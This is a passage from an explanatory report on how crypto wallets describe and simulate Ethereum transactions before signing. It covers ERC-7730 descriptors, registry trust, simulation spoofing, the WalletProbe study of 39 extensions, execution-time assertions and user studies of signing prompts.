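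The unlimited approval decoded earlier would be nearly unreadable as a number. The `tokenAmount` format therefore accepts a threshold, and when an amount reaches it, the wallet replaces the number with a message, "Unlimited" by default. The registry's Tether descriptor sets the threshold at 2^255, about half of the largest possible value, so a request for 2^256 − 1 units appears as "Unlimited USDT".

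A thief can stay under the threshold by asking for an allowance of a billion USDT, which is effectively unlimited for almost any victim but which the wallet would display as an ordinary amount. Castillo and colleagues show how a descriptor can set a lower threshold for a particular token, although the threshold in their USDT example is still far above the number of tokens in existence.

Whoever writes a descriptor also decides which fields the signer sees. Marking a field as never visible makes sense for a random number that would only distract people, but it could also hide something important. In the Blur scam, the seller signed an order with a 100% fee. A descriptor that showed the fee as a percentage would have given the seller a good chance of noticing. If the descriptor had left the fee out, the seller would have seen what looked like an ordinary sale for 5 ether. A safer way to hide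 a field is to list the values it may have. The wallet should then raise an error if the transaction contains any other value.

#### Calls inside calls

When one call contains another, the descriptor for the outer call can give the inner call the format `calldata` and specify the address it will go to. The wallet then looks for a second descriptor that matches the inner call's address and selector, so that it can display that call too. If it finds none, or doesn't support nested calls, the standard allows it to show a hash of the inner call instead, which doesn't tell the signer what that call does, even though it may be the only part of the transaction that matters.

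The format also has no way to mark an inner call as a delegatecall. Castillo acknowledged the gap early in the thread. Alex Forshtat, now one of the standard's authors, wrote there that executing a delegatecall from a smart contract account is among the most dangerous things anyone can do on Ethereum. A descriptor for a multisig can still show the field that selects the type of call, if the descriptor's author includes that field and labels it clearly.

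#### Proxies

For an upgradeable service, Castillo and colleagues recommend putting the proxy's address in the descriptor's context, because users call that address. The developer should update the descriptor whenever an upgrade changes the functions. But the old descriptor still matches after the owner replaces the code behind the proxy, even if the new code steals users' funds.

Smart contract wallets need a different approach. Thousands of Safe multisigs each have their own address, but many share the same logic contract. Because a descriptor for every address would be impractical, the descriptor specifies the logic contract, and the signer's wallet must recognize that the destination is a proxy pointing to it. If someone redirects the proxy to other code, the match fails and the wallet stops showing the description, which is the safer outcome. Forshtat pointed out that there seems to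 be no universal way to detect a proxy with confidence.

#### Batches

Some wallets let a user approve several calls at once. The standard suggests joining the calls' descriptions with "and", which could produce "Approve Example Exchange to spend 100 USDT and Swap 100 USDT for at least 0.02 WETH".

Joining the steps of a batch with "and" doesn't tell the signer whether the batch is atomic, meaning that either every step takes effect or none does. Forshtat gave the example of a batch that grants a service an unlimited allowance, swaps 100 tokens, and cancels the allowance. If the batch is atomic, the service can't take more than 100 tokens. Otherwise, a failed swap can leave the unlimited allowance in place. Forshtat proposed adding a field to distinguish the two cases.

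Later in the *EIP-7730* thread, a developer described a contract that makes a list of payments, some from the signer's funds and some from money the contract already holds. Showing every payment would mislead the signer about the cost, but showing only the first could leave out most of the cost. The developer asked how a descriptor could display only the payments that the signer funds.

#### When a description isn't available

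If no entry matches the selector, the wallet should show something like "Unknown function" with the raw arguments, and must not use another function's description. If it can't fill a gap in a sentence, it must drop the whole sentence and show the basic intent and the separate fields. If it doesn't recognise a token, it should show the raw number with a warning. If the amount is encrypted, as it is in some newer tokens, and the wallet can't decrypt it, the wallet should show a placeholder.

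When a wallet can't describe a request in plain language, it often falls back to blind signing. Ledger tells wallet developers that its devices do this for typed messages that have no matching descriptor.

### Who writes descriptors and who checks them

Castillo and colleagues expect application developers to write most descriptors, because developers know best what their contracts do. Software can do part of the work. In a guide from Monad, another blockchain that runs Ethereum-style contracts, a tool generates a first draft from the ABI and the developer rewrites the labels in ordinary English. Ledger's *The Evolution of Clear Signing* (2026) describes two tools the company offers, both based on language models. One generates a descriptor from a contract's source code, and the other audits a finished descriptor for security problems.

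For now, the standard calls for all text in descriptors to be in English, so someone who doesn't read English may have little idea what a transaction does, even when it is clearly described.

The developer submits the file to a public registry on GitHub. According to *Implement ERC-7730*, a guide from Clear Signing, the initiative that promotes the standard, automated checks first look for format errors and confirm that the selectors match the contract and that the contract exists at the stated address. Maintainers then read the descriptions and labels. According to Ledger, the most common reasons for rejection include addresses that don't belong to the claimed application and misleading or incomplete labels.

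In 2024, according to Ledger's *ERC7730*, Ledger reviewed every submission to the registry itself and described the process as whitelisting. The plan now is to accept more files and let each wallet decide which ones to use. Sourcify stresses that inclusion in the registry doesn't make a descriptor safe or approved, and the initiative's guide warns wallet developers that the registry can contain malicious entries "by design".

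So a wallet needs another basis for accepting a descriptor, and a companion standard, ERC-8176, is meant to provide one. An auditor compares the descriptor with the contract's code and publishes an attestation, a signed statement that the description is accurate. The wallet keeps a list of trusted auditors and can ignore any descriptor that none of them has attested. Each attestation applies to a particular file, so the wallet can also detect whether someone altered the file on its way to the device. The security firm Cyfrin has published the first round of attestations.

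Clear Signing's *Governance* rules out a single trust policy for all wallets, so each wallet's maker decides which auditors to trust. This prevents one organisation from controlling what everyone reads, but two wallets may describe the same transaction differently, or one may describe it while the other refuses to. Most users will never see the list of auditors, so in effect they trust their wallet's maker to have chosen good ones.

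#### Withdrawing a description

Descriptions can also become wrong after an auditor has approved them. Under ERC-8176, the auditor can revoke an attestation on the blockchain. Bartosz Rozwarski, another of the standard's authors, argued in the thread that this is enough, since a wallet that finds no valid attestation will not show the description. Forshtat disagreed. He expects people to fall back on blind signing for many years because so many contracts will have no descriptor. If a hacked contract loses its description, it will look like all the other contracts without one, and users may sign anyway. He wants wallets to distinguish contracts whose descriptors were removed because they became malicious, and to warn users about them.

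The registry has critics. One participant in the thread called centralised registries "honeypots", because an attacker who compromised one could deceive a very large number of people at once. *ERC-8283*, a proposal for a registry on the blockchain, warns that if wallets block transactions that have no description, whoever maintains the registry will control which contracts people can use. Under the proposal, anyone could add a descriptor, and wallets would rely on attestations to sort good entries from bad. Attestations also reduce the danger of a compromised registry, but only for wallets that check them.

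### Attacks on the description

Castillo and colleagues warn that attackers could use the format to make unsafe transactions look harmless. The main threats they list, with the defences they recommend, are these:

| Threat | How it works | Defence |
|---|---|---|
| Misapplied descriptor | A harmless description appears on a call to the wrong contract. | The author sets a narrow context, and the wallet checks every condition in it. |
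| Registry poisoning | Someone publishes a valid but misleading descriptor. | The registry verifies who submitted each file and what authority they have over the contract. It also keeps a public history, requires several people to approve changes, and watches for mass submissions. |
| Spoofed token name | A worthless token's contract reports the symbol "USDT" and six decimals. | The wallet keeps a list of well-known tokens and warns about unknown ones. |
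| Substituted address name | A compromised name service links a trusted name to an attacker's address. | The wallet shows the full address beside the name and indicates where the name came from. |
| Injected text | A token's name contains "to vitalik.eth", so the sentence seems to identify a different recipient. | The wallet validates inserted values as strictly as separate fields, and lets the signer see those fields. |
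| Overlong values | A very long value pushes important details off the screen. | Authors test their sentences with long values, and the wallet gives easy access to the separate fields. |

In the standard's example of a spoofed token, a person sends a worthless token thinking it is USDT, so they lose little. The trick would be more profitable in a swap, where the victim reads that they will get USDT but pays real money for a worthless token.

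Honest mistakes can have similar effects. One of the standard's examples gives the token Dai six decimals, but Dai has 18. A wallet with the same error in its data would display Dai amounts a trillion times too large.

Several of these defences are only recommendations, and the rules for running a registry are outside the standard's scope. Even a correct descriptor can't stop a simpler attack, in which a compromised front end requests a call to a genuine contract with the attacker's address as the recipient. The wallet will describe the call accurately, and the signer has to notice the wrong address. Castillo and colleagues suggest that future work could tie each front end to a verified list of contracts. That would prevent a switch to a different contract, but wouldn't by itself catch a wrong recipient.

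A correct description also helps only if the device signs the data it displayed. Faridi (2026) reports in *Crypto Hardware Wallet Firm Ledger Addresses Ethereum App Signing Flaw Amid Disclosure* that a timing flaw in Ledger's Ethereum app put this in doubt in some cases.

### Adoption so far

Ledger launched its clear signing project in 2023 and released the first version of ERC-7730 for general use in 2025. Ledger itself says that version was too closely tied to its products for others to adopt easily. It also took a lot of work to maintain, and some common types of contract needed dozens of separate files.

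On 12 May 2026 the Ethereum Foundation took over as host of the registry and launched a second version together with a working group. Sourcify's *Making Clear Signing the default on Ethereum* lists Ledger, Trezor, MetaMask, WalletConnect, Fireblocks, Cyfrin and Blockaid among the group's members. Version 2 added the sentence templates, encrypted amounts and better support for tokens on other blockchains. Hardware wallets may not support all of its advanced features.

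As of November 2026, ERC-7730 is still officially a "Draft", although Sourcify wrote at the launch that it was "no longer a draft to bet on". Each released version of the file format is nonetheless fixed. Version 1.0.0 is deprecated, 2.1.0 is current, and the authors are working on version 3.

Bankless' *Ethereum's Fix for Blind Signing* reported in May 2026 that more than 40 protocols had published descriptors, including the lending service Aave, the exchange Uniswap and the multisig maker Safe. Sourcify's list of live implementations contains three wallet makers: Ledger, Trezor and Ambire. MetaMask belongs to the working group but isn't on the list. WalletConnect, whose software links wallets to applications, supports the effort and says it connects more than 700 wallets, but those wallets can't necessarily display descriptors.

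Nobody seems to have published the most important number, the share of real transactions that people see with a description. Comparing 40 protocols with the more than 28 million verified contracts in Sourcify's database, which span over 180 blockchains, makes coverage look smaller than it is, because one protocol can have many contracts and a few popular contracts handle a large part of the traffic. Sourcify's estimate that ERC-7730 can solve "maybe 99% of cases" refers to what the format can express, not to how many descriptors exist.

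Coverage also depends on which wallet sends the request. Ledger says its devices show descriptions for requests from another company's wallet only if that company has a clear signing agreement with Ledger. *Enable blind signing in Ledger Nano*, an undated help page from the popular software wallet Phantom, tells Ledger owners that they must turn on blind signing to use applications on Solana and Ethereum. Many people whose devices can show descriptions may therefore still be signing blind, even for contracts that have descriptors.

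Solana is further behind. Tangem's *Why Some Blockchains Hide What You Sign* explains that the network has no standard equivalent of the ABI. Each program's developers choose how to encode its data, and many don't publish the encoding. Tangem, which makes hardware wallets that compete with Ledger's, says most of the volume in Solana's financial applications requires blind signing, but gives no measurement. In November 2026 Ledger announced that it had contributed to a clear signing standard for Solana, which is meant to present a transaction's several instructions as a single intent.

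### Description versus simulation

Ledger argues that the two main alternatives to descriptors, ABIs and simulation, are inadequate on their own. An ABI lets a wallet decode a call but can't show whether the contract is trustworthy or what the call is for. Simulation shows the predicted result without the context. Ledger gives the example of a transfer between blockchains, in which a person hands over tokens on one network and receives them later on another. A simulation of the first network shows only the tokens leaving, so a legitimate transfer looks like a total loss.

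Ledger has a commercial interest in this argument because it sells devices that display the descriptions and makes agreements with other wallets that want to use them. When it handed over the registry, it added that its own customers would still get the best experience. The example is still sound, since a simulation can't show a payment that will happen later on a network it doesn't cover. Ledger's touchscreen devices combine the descriptions with a service that screens transactions for suspicious patterns.

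A descriptor gives only its writer's claim about what a call does. A contributor posting as PatrickAlphaC illustrated this in the thread with a function that checks a stored number. The function deposits the caller's collateral while the number is 1, but takes the caller's funds if the owner changes it. The owner could change the number after an auditor had read the code and attested to the label "Deposit collateral", and the address, selector and description would all still match.

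This can also happen without bad intent. Some token contracts let an administrator pause transfers or block certain accounts. A wallet would then display "Send 100 USDT" for a transaction that will fail.

PatrickAlphaC proposed that descriptors list the stored values on which their accuracy depends. The wallet would look up the current values before showing the description, and if one had changed, it could warn the user or treat the call as unreadable. This check is quick, but it relies on the descriptor's author to list the right values, and a dishonest author wouldn't. It also can't detect a change made after the user signs but before the transaction runs. Wallets could make exceptions for contracts they trust, such as USDC's, whose owner can also change its code.

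Forshtat wants hardware wallets to show simulated results next to the description. He argues that a contract's code is in effect another input to the transaction, and that users can't understand this code, but most people can understand which balances and permissions will change. Showing both seems better, because each method catches errors that the other misses. A description can explain that the tokens leaving one network will arrive on another. A simulation of PatrickAlphaC's function, run after the owner changed the number, would show the caller's funds leaving even though the label still read "Deposit collateral".

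## Simulating the transaction before signing

A simulation runs the contract's actual code, so misleading function names and outdated descriptors don't affect the result. It doesn't need a signature, because Ethereum's software can test a transaction from any address.

The *Web3 Transaction Simulation White Paper* (2025) from Zengo, which makes a software wallet, calls simulation the de facto standard solution for transactions that people can't interpret. Working out what a contract will do with a given input by analyzing its code is very hard, but running the code in a contained environment and looking at the result is fairly easy.

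### How a wallet produces a preview

The details differ between wallets, but the usual steps are these:

1. The wallet checks the raw request. If the data or the signing method already looks dangerous, it can warn the user without simulating anything.
2. It sends the unsigned transaction to a simulator, which often runs on a company's server. MetaMask uses its own central server for this, according to MetaMask's *What are transaction simulations?*.
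3. The simulator copies the latest state of the blockchain, including balances, contract code and stored values.
4. It executes the transaction on the copy, along with every call that one contract makes to another. The real ledger doesn't change.
5. It collects the events, which are log entries that contracts write as they run, and the changes to the contracts' storage.
6. It works out how the user's balances differ before and after.
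7. It adds token names, decimal points and prices. Tenderly, which provides simulations to wallet developers, can return the changes in dollars.
8. The wallet looks for signs of theft in the results and shows the user the preview with any warnings.

Suppose someone has 12,000 USDC and wants to swap 10,000 of it for WETH, a token that represents ether one for one. The exchange keeps a pool of 2,000,000 USDC and 500 WETH, which implies a price of 4,000 USDC. It charges a fee of 0.3%, so 9,970 USDC count towards the trade. Many exchanges set the price by keeping the product of the two reserves constant, which gives:

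```
WETH received = 500 × 9,970 / (2,000,000 + 9,970) = 2.4801
```

The simulator gets this number by running the exchange's code, and finds these changes:

| Stored value | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's USDC | 12,000 | 2,000 | −10,000 |
| User's WETH | 0 | 2.4801 | +2.4801 |
| Pool's USDC | 2,000,000 | 2,010,000 | +10,000 |
| Pool's WETH | 500 | 497.5199 | −2.4801 |
| Exchange's allowance over the user's USDC | 10,000 | 0 | −10,000 |

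A typical preview shows only the first two rows, perhaps with a value of $9,921 beside the WETH. The fee accounts for $30 of the missing $79, and the trade's own effect on the price accounts for the rest.

Most simulators find a transaction's transfers by reading the events that contracts log. This is convenient because standard tokens all log transfers in the same way. However, Zengo notes that some early tokens, such as CryptoKitties, log them differently, so simulators need special rules to detect those transfers. A malicious contract can also log a transfer that never happened, since an event only proves that a contract's code wrote it.

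*Phantom Events* (2025), a study of forged logs, describes a theft of $1.04 million in February 2024. A forged transfer of fake USDT had put a lookalike address in the victim's transaction history, as in Binance's mistaken payment of 20 million USDT. A preview built from events can also show forged transfers. For well-known tokens, a simulator can avoid this by comparing the stored balances before and after the transaction. That doesn't help with an unknown token, because its contract can report any balance.

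### What an accurate preview leaves out

An unlimited approval changes no balances except to deduct the network fee, so a preview that shows only balance changes would not reveal it. A simulator that also reads approval events can report the permission. Zengo recommends that wallets explain what an approval allows and show the spender's reputation. It considers an approval a red flag if the spender is an ordinary account rather than a contract.

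Changes of control are harder to show. Someone could sign over the ownership of a contract, or replace the code behind a proxy, and no balance would change until the new owner emptied the contract in a later transaction. According to Zengo, mainstream simulators don't detect operations that are neither transfers nor approvals. A full list of storage changes would include the new owner, but only as a different number in a numbered slot. In *EIP-7906*, a discussion thread about a proposed change to Ethereum, Forshtat (posting as alex-forshtat-tbk) said he was working on a format that would describe a contract's storage to signers in readable terms.

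Some transactions look worse in a preview than they are. Ledger gives the example of a transfer between blockchains. A withdrawal that joins a queue and pays out days later has the same problem.

When a user signs an off-chain message, the simulator has no transaction to run. A wallet can decode a permit and predict the effect of submitting it, but the prediction would show only a new allowance, because the theft comes in a separate transaction that the thief hasn't written yet. To simulate an NFT listing, the wallet would have to guess who will use the signature and what other data they will submit with it.

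The preview also describes only the transaction that the simulator received. If malware sends a different one to the hardware wallet, the preview can still look normal, as it did to the signers of the lending service Radiant before a theft in 2024.

Even so, simulation protects against much of the danger. Zengo's *Security vulnerability in popular web3 transaction simulation solutions* (2023) argues that the greatest risk to users comes from malicious websites that request harmful calls to legitimate contracts, because those contracts already control the user's tokens. An attacker who uses a malicious contract must first persuade the victim to send it something. Legitimate token contracts are not written to behave differently in a simulation, so the preview will normally show the tokens leaving.

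### Why execution can differ from the preview

#### Another transaction runs first

In the swap above, suppose another trader buys WETH from the same pool with 200,000 USDC before the user's transaction runs. The pool then holds 2,200,000 USDC and 454.67 WETH, and the user gets 2.0512 WETH, 17% less than the preview showed.

The other trader may have done this deliberately. Pending transactions are often public, so a trader can see the swap coming, buy first, wait for the swap to push the price up further, and then sell. With these numbers, the trader would make about 638 USDC before network fees. The user would get about $1,716 less than expected, and most of that loss would go to the pool.

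An attacker who controls a contract can change what a transaction does after the wallet has simulated it. Scam Sniffer's *Transaction Simulation Spoofing* describes a victim who lost 143.45 ether, worth about $460,895, this way. A phishing site offered a "Claim" transaction, and the wallet's simulation showed the victim receiving a tiny amount of ether. The attackers then changed the contract's stored state. About 30 seconds later, the victim signed, and the transaction emptied the wallet.

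At the time, an ordinary account could send ether only by stating the amount in its own transaction. The request therefore presumably included the full 143.45 ether, and the contract returned it during the simulation, so the net change looked harmless. A wallet that showed the amounts sent and returned separately would have given the victim a better chance of noticing the danger.

A fresh simulation would also have helped, since the victim signed after the change. Scam Sniffer recommends that wallets refresh the preview before critical operations, show the time and block it applies to, and warn when it is old. MetaMask now refreshes its simulation of a pending request about every three seconds, according to *Bug*, a developer's report on the wallet's software. The developer complained that these repeat simulations sometimes used an outdated fee limit, which made MetaMask warn that a transaction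 was "likely to fail" when it would have succeeded.

Refreshing the preview doesn't help if the attacker waits until after the signature. *Dissecting TOCTOU Attacks*, by Blockaid, which sells security services to wallets, describes such a theft on Solana. (TOCTOU stands for "time of check to time of use", the gap between checking something and acting on it.) The attacker's website received the signed transaction and held it back. The attacker then ran another transaction that changed the program's state, submitted the victim's transaction seven blocks later, and took about $3,000. Solana transactions normally expire after about a minute, which limits the delay, unless they use a durable nonce.

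Such thefts were a small part of phishing losses in early 2025. CryptoSlate's *Crypto phishing scams drained $10.25 million in January*, based on Scam Sniffer's figures, attributed about $471,000 of that month's losses to simulation spoofing. The theft of 143.45 ether seems to account for nearly all of that amount.

#### Time passes

A contract can read the current time and act on it, so an auction may close or a loan may accrue interest between the preview and the execution, even if nobody else sends a transaction. Contracts can also read the fee the user pays and the address that collects fees for the current block. The simulator doesn't know all of these values in advance, so it has to assume some of them.

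#### The contract detects the simulation

If the simulator always uses the same unrealistic values, a malicious contract can check for them, run harmlessly in the simulation, and then steal from the user in the real transaction. Zengo named this a red pill attack, after the pill in *The Matrix* that reveals whether someone is living in a simulation.

Some simulators filled in an address of all zeros for the block's fee collector, unlike the real network, so a contract could detect that it was being simulated and behave differently. Zengo demonstrated this in Coinbase's wallet with a test contract. The preview showed the user receiving about $30 in WETH for a payment worth about 10 cents, but the real transaction took the payment and returned nothing. Zengo concluded that the user would have been better off with no simulation.

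Almost every simulator Zengo inspected was vulnerable to some version of the attack. TechTarget's *ZenGo finds transaction simulation flaw in Coinbase others* lists Coinbase Wallet, Rabby, Blowfish, Pocket Universe and Fire among the affected products. Zengo had found no evidence that criminals were using the method, although one person had contacted the company about a possible case.

The fix was fairly simple: simulators began to use realistic values, such as the previous block's fee collector and the fee the user had selected. Most vendors made the change quickly. A determined attacker may still find some difference between simulation and live execution, and tests in 2025 showed that two major wallets had not removed some of these differences.

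### WalletProbe's test of 39 browser extensions

*WalletProbe* is the broadest test of previews and warnings so far. Hu, He and Wang chose 39 browser extensions with about 110 million monthly users in total. Thirty-four were wallets and five were security checkers, which inspect a request before it reaches the wallet.

The researchers collected real transactions, example messages from Ethereum's standards and reports of known scams. Their software changed these inputs in many ways, such as swapping an address or setting an amount to zero, and submitted them to each extension. Because the code of most of the extensions is private, the software took screenshots and read the text in them. It then looked for missing warnings, hidden information and previews that didn't match what happened on the blockchain.

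It found 13 types of weakness:

| Component | Weakness | Extensions affected |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator | An earlier transaction in the same block can change the result | All 10 that simulate |
| Simulator | A contract can exploit the simulator's default values | 2 of those 10 |
| Warnings | The extension allows `eth_sign` without a warning | 12 |
| Warnings | A harmless change to the format of the calldata prevents a warning | 14 |
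| Warnings | Some dangerous approvals produce no warning | 29 |
| Warnings | The extension misses some NFT listings that pay the seller almost nothing | 34 |
| Warnings | A payment to a known phishing address produces no warning | 29 |
| Warnings | Well-known scam function names produce no warning | 15 |
| Warnings | A message is for a different blockchain or website from the one in use | 29 |
| Warnings | The extension can't decode a text message but doesn't warn the user | 39 |
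| Display | Token details are incomplete, or users can edit them misleadingly | 7 |
| Display | A lookup in the name service can lead to the wrong address | Every extension that looks up names |
| Display | Important fields are hidden or unreadable | 33 |

Every extension had at least three of these weaknesses, and the average was 4.9. By the time of writing, 16 development teams had confirmed the findings and 26 issues had been fixed.

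All ten simulators simulated each transaction on its own, so none could account for another transaction that ran first. The researchers call this an inherent limitation. They suggest that wallets warn about contracts whose results are easy to manipulate this way.

Only MetaMask and Rabby had exploitable default values. MetaMask, for example, set the fee rate to zero when simulating Ethereum transactions. The other eight extensions hid the preview when a transaction depended on such values, and MetaMask and Rabby adopted the same policy after the researchers contacted them. This policy also hides the preview for some honest transactions, but that seems better than showing a false one.

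The researchers searched contracts deployed between January and November 2024 to see whether criminals had used the method. They found 26 that made payments or outside calls depending on one of these values. They report $60,000 in losses, but it isn't clear whether that is the total or the average per contract. The search relied on patterns in the code, so it may have included contracts that check the fee for an innocent reason.

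#### Warnings about approvals

The results for approvals are more worrying, because approvals are common in phishing. Of the 39 extensions, 26 failed to flag some of the less familiar functions and messages that grant permissions, and 20 treated equivalent permissions differently. Some warned about `setApprovalForAll`, which gives someone control over all of a user's NFTs in a collection, but not about an `approve` call for the largest possible amount. MetaMask showed a warning for `setApprovalForAll`, an ordinary notification for the `approve` call, and no special notice for a standard permit.

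The researchers counted 1,146,213 unlimited `approve` transactions on Ethereum between April 2024 and April 2025, and took this as a sign of widespread potential exploitation. But many honest services also request unlimited allowances to save users from approving again, so the count is weak evidence of theft. This also makes warnings hard to design, because a wallet that warned equally strongly about every unlimited approval would show the warning constantly during normal use.

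#### Warnings about addresses and functions

Lists of known scam addresses worked badly in most of the extensions that had them. The researchers tested 1,000 phishing addresses that Scam Sniffer had reported between January 2024 and March 2025. Of the ten extensions that could recognise risky addresses, only Phantom, Coinbase and Core recognised all 1,000. The other seven caught 8.56% on average and missed every address reported in the last two months of that period.

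Twenty-four extensions flagged all 17 scam function names in the test, such as `ClaimRewards`, and the other 15 flagged none. The researchers found 7,049 contracts using these names that took money and gave nothing back, costing victims more than $15.5 million. Scammers can easily evade a list of names, so the researchers recommend comparing the name with the simulated result. If the name implies a reward but the user's balance goes down in the simulation, the wallet should warn the user.

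*DeepTx* (2025) combines more kinds of evidence. It simulates the transaction and extracts the full chain of calls and the code that ran. It also checks the website's address, when available, and looks for rapid sequences of transactions from the same sender. These can be a sign of a phishing page that repeatedly requests confirmation. A language model then assesses the evidence, which could catch scams that don't match a fixed rule, but the simulation still predicts only one possible outcome.

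*WalletProbe* tested extension versions available up to April 2025, with default settings. It ran them on a test network, where some warning services may not work fully, so the study may overstate the gaps on the real network. But it covered only popular extensions, and smaller ones may well be worse.

### Conditions enforced at execution

A preview is a prediction that the network does not use when it runs the transaction, so the actual result can differ. The strongest remedy is to put limits in the transaction itself, so that it fails if the result differs too much from the preview. If it fails, the user still pays the network fee but keeps the assets.

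#### Minimum output

Exchanges have long done this for swaps. In the earlier example, the request could include a minimum of 2.4553 WETH, 1% below the predicted amount. If another trader moved the price so that the swap would yield only 2.0512 WETH, the exchange's contract would cancel the swap.

LI.FI, which provides software for building such transactions, can derive the limit from a simulation and write it into the calldata. The check against that limit always passes in the simulation used to set it, but fails on the blockchain if the price has since moved too far.

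A minimum leaves some room for manipulation, because another trader can still take most of the 1%. If the user sets a tighter limit, more swaps will fail when the price moves for ordinary reasons. A malicious website can also set the minimum to zero, and a malicious contract can ignore it.

#### Post-conditions

On Stacks, a blockchain linked to Bitcoin, a signed transaction can specify which assets may leave an account and in what amounts, according to Stacks' *Post Conditions*. The network enforces these limits outside the contract, which can't change them. If running the contract would break the limits, the network aborts the whole transaction.

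The amounts can be ranges. Stacks gives the example of a call that may take between 0 and 1 STX, the network's own currency. A transaction also has a mode that determines what happens to assets it doesn't list. In "deny" mode, any unlisted transfer makes the transaction fail, which would stop a hidden transfer of a valuable NFT. A newer version of the rules also covers staking, in which people lock up their STX. This prevents a contract from unexpectedly changing their staking position.

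Post-conditions check only what an account sends. Hiro, which makes developer tools for Stacks, points out that they can't guarantee the user receives anything. Someone could limit a purchase to 100 STX, pay exactly that, and get nothing back. The website's developer usually writes the conditions, so a dishonest developer can make them too loose. The wallet displays them before the transaction goes out, but the user has to notice the problem.

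#### Assertion instructions

On Solana, the wallet can add the conditions itself. In *Phantom enhances anti-spoofing transaction security using Lighthouse Protocol* (Berger), Phantom describes "guard instructions" that compare the actual result with the preview and stop the transaction if they differ materially. The instructions use Lighthouse, a public Solana program for such checks. QuickNode gives the example of an assertion that a user's account still holds at least 90 tokens after a swap.

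An assertion in the transaction would defeat the theft that Blockaid described, since the attacker can change the program's state but can't remove an instruction from a signed transaction. Blockaid notes that the extra instructions can push a transaction over Solana's maximum size, and that most thefts on Solana don't involve a false preview. If the preview shows the tokens leaving and the user approves anyway, the assertion passes. Blockaid's reasoning is sound, though it sells other kinds of protection and so has an interest in making this point.

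The wallet also has to add its checks before anyone signs, because adding an instruction would invalidate any existing signature.

MetaMask offers a similar feature on Ethereum and several other networks, for accounts that run contract code. By default, it applies when the user deals with a contract that MetaMask doesn't trust. The account's code checks the result and cancels the transaction if it doesn't match the simulation. The extra computation increases network fees. MetaMask's developer documentation includes such conditions, for example a minimum increase or maximum decrease in a token balance.

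MetaMask says this guarantees that the result will match the confirmation screen, but the guarantee can cover only what the screen shows. Forshtat argues that an account can check its own token balances but has no practical way to confirm that no allowance changed, because it would have to check every possible spender for every token. It also can't read values that other contracts keep private, such as the address of the code behind some proxies. In the same thread, a participant who works with Safe multisigs described the same problem with Safe's existing checks, which cover only what their developers thought to list, while attackers tend to use something not on the list.

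#### Checking everything that changed

*EIP-7906* (Forshtat, Nacson and colleagues, 2025) proposes a change to the Ethereum protocol. After the main part of a transaction had run, a final read-only step could examine every change it made to balances, storage, contract code and account counters, and every event it logged. If the step found something the signer hadn't allowed, the network would undo the main part but keep the fee. A wallet could then enforce a rule such as "these two balances may change, and nothing else".

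The proposal is still a draft, and Ethereum's developers haven't decided whether to include it in a future upgrade. The developers of Geth, a widely used program for running Ethereum nodes, consider it one of the most critical security improvements available.

Participants in the thread disagreed about what wallets should check. Strict rules on storage would break many legitimate swaps, because a price change may send a swap through different pools and so alter different stored values. One participant preferred to check events, which correspond more closely to what people care about, such as giving one token and receiving another. Forshtat replied that a contract can make dangerous changes without logging any event. For example, an attacker who tricks a multisig into a malicious delegatecall could silently add owners. He accepted events as a useful addition for well-known tokens, but not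 as the only check.

The checks need reliable reference values too. If an assertion reads the current price from an outside contract, the transaction may have just manipulated that price. Forshtat and colleagues therefore recommend fixing minimum amounts and permitted spenders at the time of signing. They also warn that an incomplete assertion can create a false sense of security, and say developers should treat it as no better than no assertion at all.

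The proposal's security section describes more limited protection than the "absolutely zero unintended consequences" that Forshtat said in the thread it would ensure. An assertion covers one transaction on one blockchain. It can't control what happens after a bridge deposit reaches another network, or when a queued withdrawal pays out. It also doesn't affect permissions the user has already given. A thief who holds a permit from last month can use it in their own transaction, which doesn't include the victim's assertion.

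## Testing whether people understand the prompt

Descriptions, previews and warnings protect people only if they change their decisions. The test of 39 browser extensions measured what the software displayed, not whether people chose to sign. To find out whether a readable prompt helps, researchers have to show people both harmful and harmless requests and record which ones they sign.

### What people look at

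Qin and Duan first surveyed 50 people, most of them experienced wallet users. In a signing request, 78% checked the amount and 71% the recipient's address, but few looked at the network or the expiry date. Respondents found function names hardest to understand. Most (64%) based their trust mainly on a familiar wallet or brand, while 32% relied on contract data they could verify. These habits suit a plain payment better than a permit, where it matters how long the permission lasts.

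Next, 30 people looked at eight simulated requests in the style of MetaMask, and they could hardly tell a phishing request from a harmless login to OpenSea. Twelve people (40%) signed the phishing request, and 14 (46.7%) signed the login. On average they rated the login as slightly riskier, and they were about equally confident in all their decisions. A study that used only harmful requests would have missed this, and a prompt that scared people into refusing everything would have received a perfect score.

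People can also understand what a transaction is for without knowing how it can go wrong. In *Understanding End-User Perception of Transfer Risks in Smart Contracts*, Panicker, Soremekun and colleagues (2024) showed 110 people MetaMask's screens for a USDT transfer. While 82.7% understood the outcome of a successful transfer, at most 35.8% thought the screens were enough to understand the risks, such as the token's administrator pausing the contract or blocking the user. Many also believed in risks that the researchers had made up.

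### The Signature Semantic Decoder

Qin and Duan then built a prototype called the Signature Semantic Decoder. It parses a request, uses templates and the contract's ABI to match technical values to roles such as "spender", and looks for known risky patterns. A panel beside the usual signing screen shows a plain-language summary, the main details, and a green, yellow or red risk label with a short reason.

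They tested it on 128 people who had all signed blockchain transactions before. Half saw an imitation of MetaMask's ordinary screen, and half saw the same screen with the decoder. Each person decided whether to sign six requests, which experts had classified by risk beforehand. These are the shares who signed:

| Request | Risk class | Ordinary screen | With decoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenSea login | Low | 61.5% | 86.3% |
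| Creating an NFT | Low | 57.7% | 92.2% |
| Governance vote | Medium | 69.2% | 66.7% |
| Bridge (transfer between blockchains) | Medium | 73.1% | 51.0% |
| Unlimited approval | High | 36.5% | 9.8% |
| Phishing request | High | 32.7% | 17.7% |

Qin and Duan report that average accuracy rose from 67.9% to 84.2% with the decoder. People signed more of the low-risk requests and fewer of the high-risk ones, so the decoder didn't just make them more cautious. They also rated the work less mentally demanding, at 42.6 out of 100 compared with 67.8.

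The bridge result is harder to interpret because Qin and Duan define a correct decision as signing low-risk requests and rejecting high-risk ones, so there is no correct decision for medium-risk ones. Refusing a bridge could be sensible if the person wanted to check the website first, but participants could only sign or reject. They had been told they were using the service to move tokens, and nothing suggests that this request was malicious, so I'm inclined to count the fall as a drawback.

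Several participants complained that they couldn't tell why the decoder had rated something medium or low risk, so the yellow label may have discouraged people from signing without showing them what to check. But the label can't be the whole explanation, because the vote was also medium-risk and people signed it almost as often as before.

### Problems with the experiment

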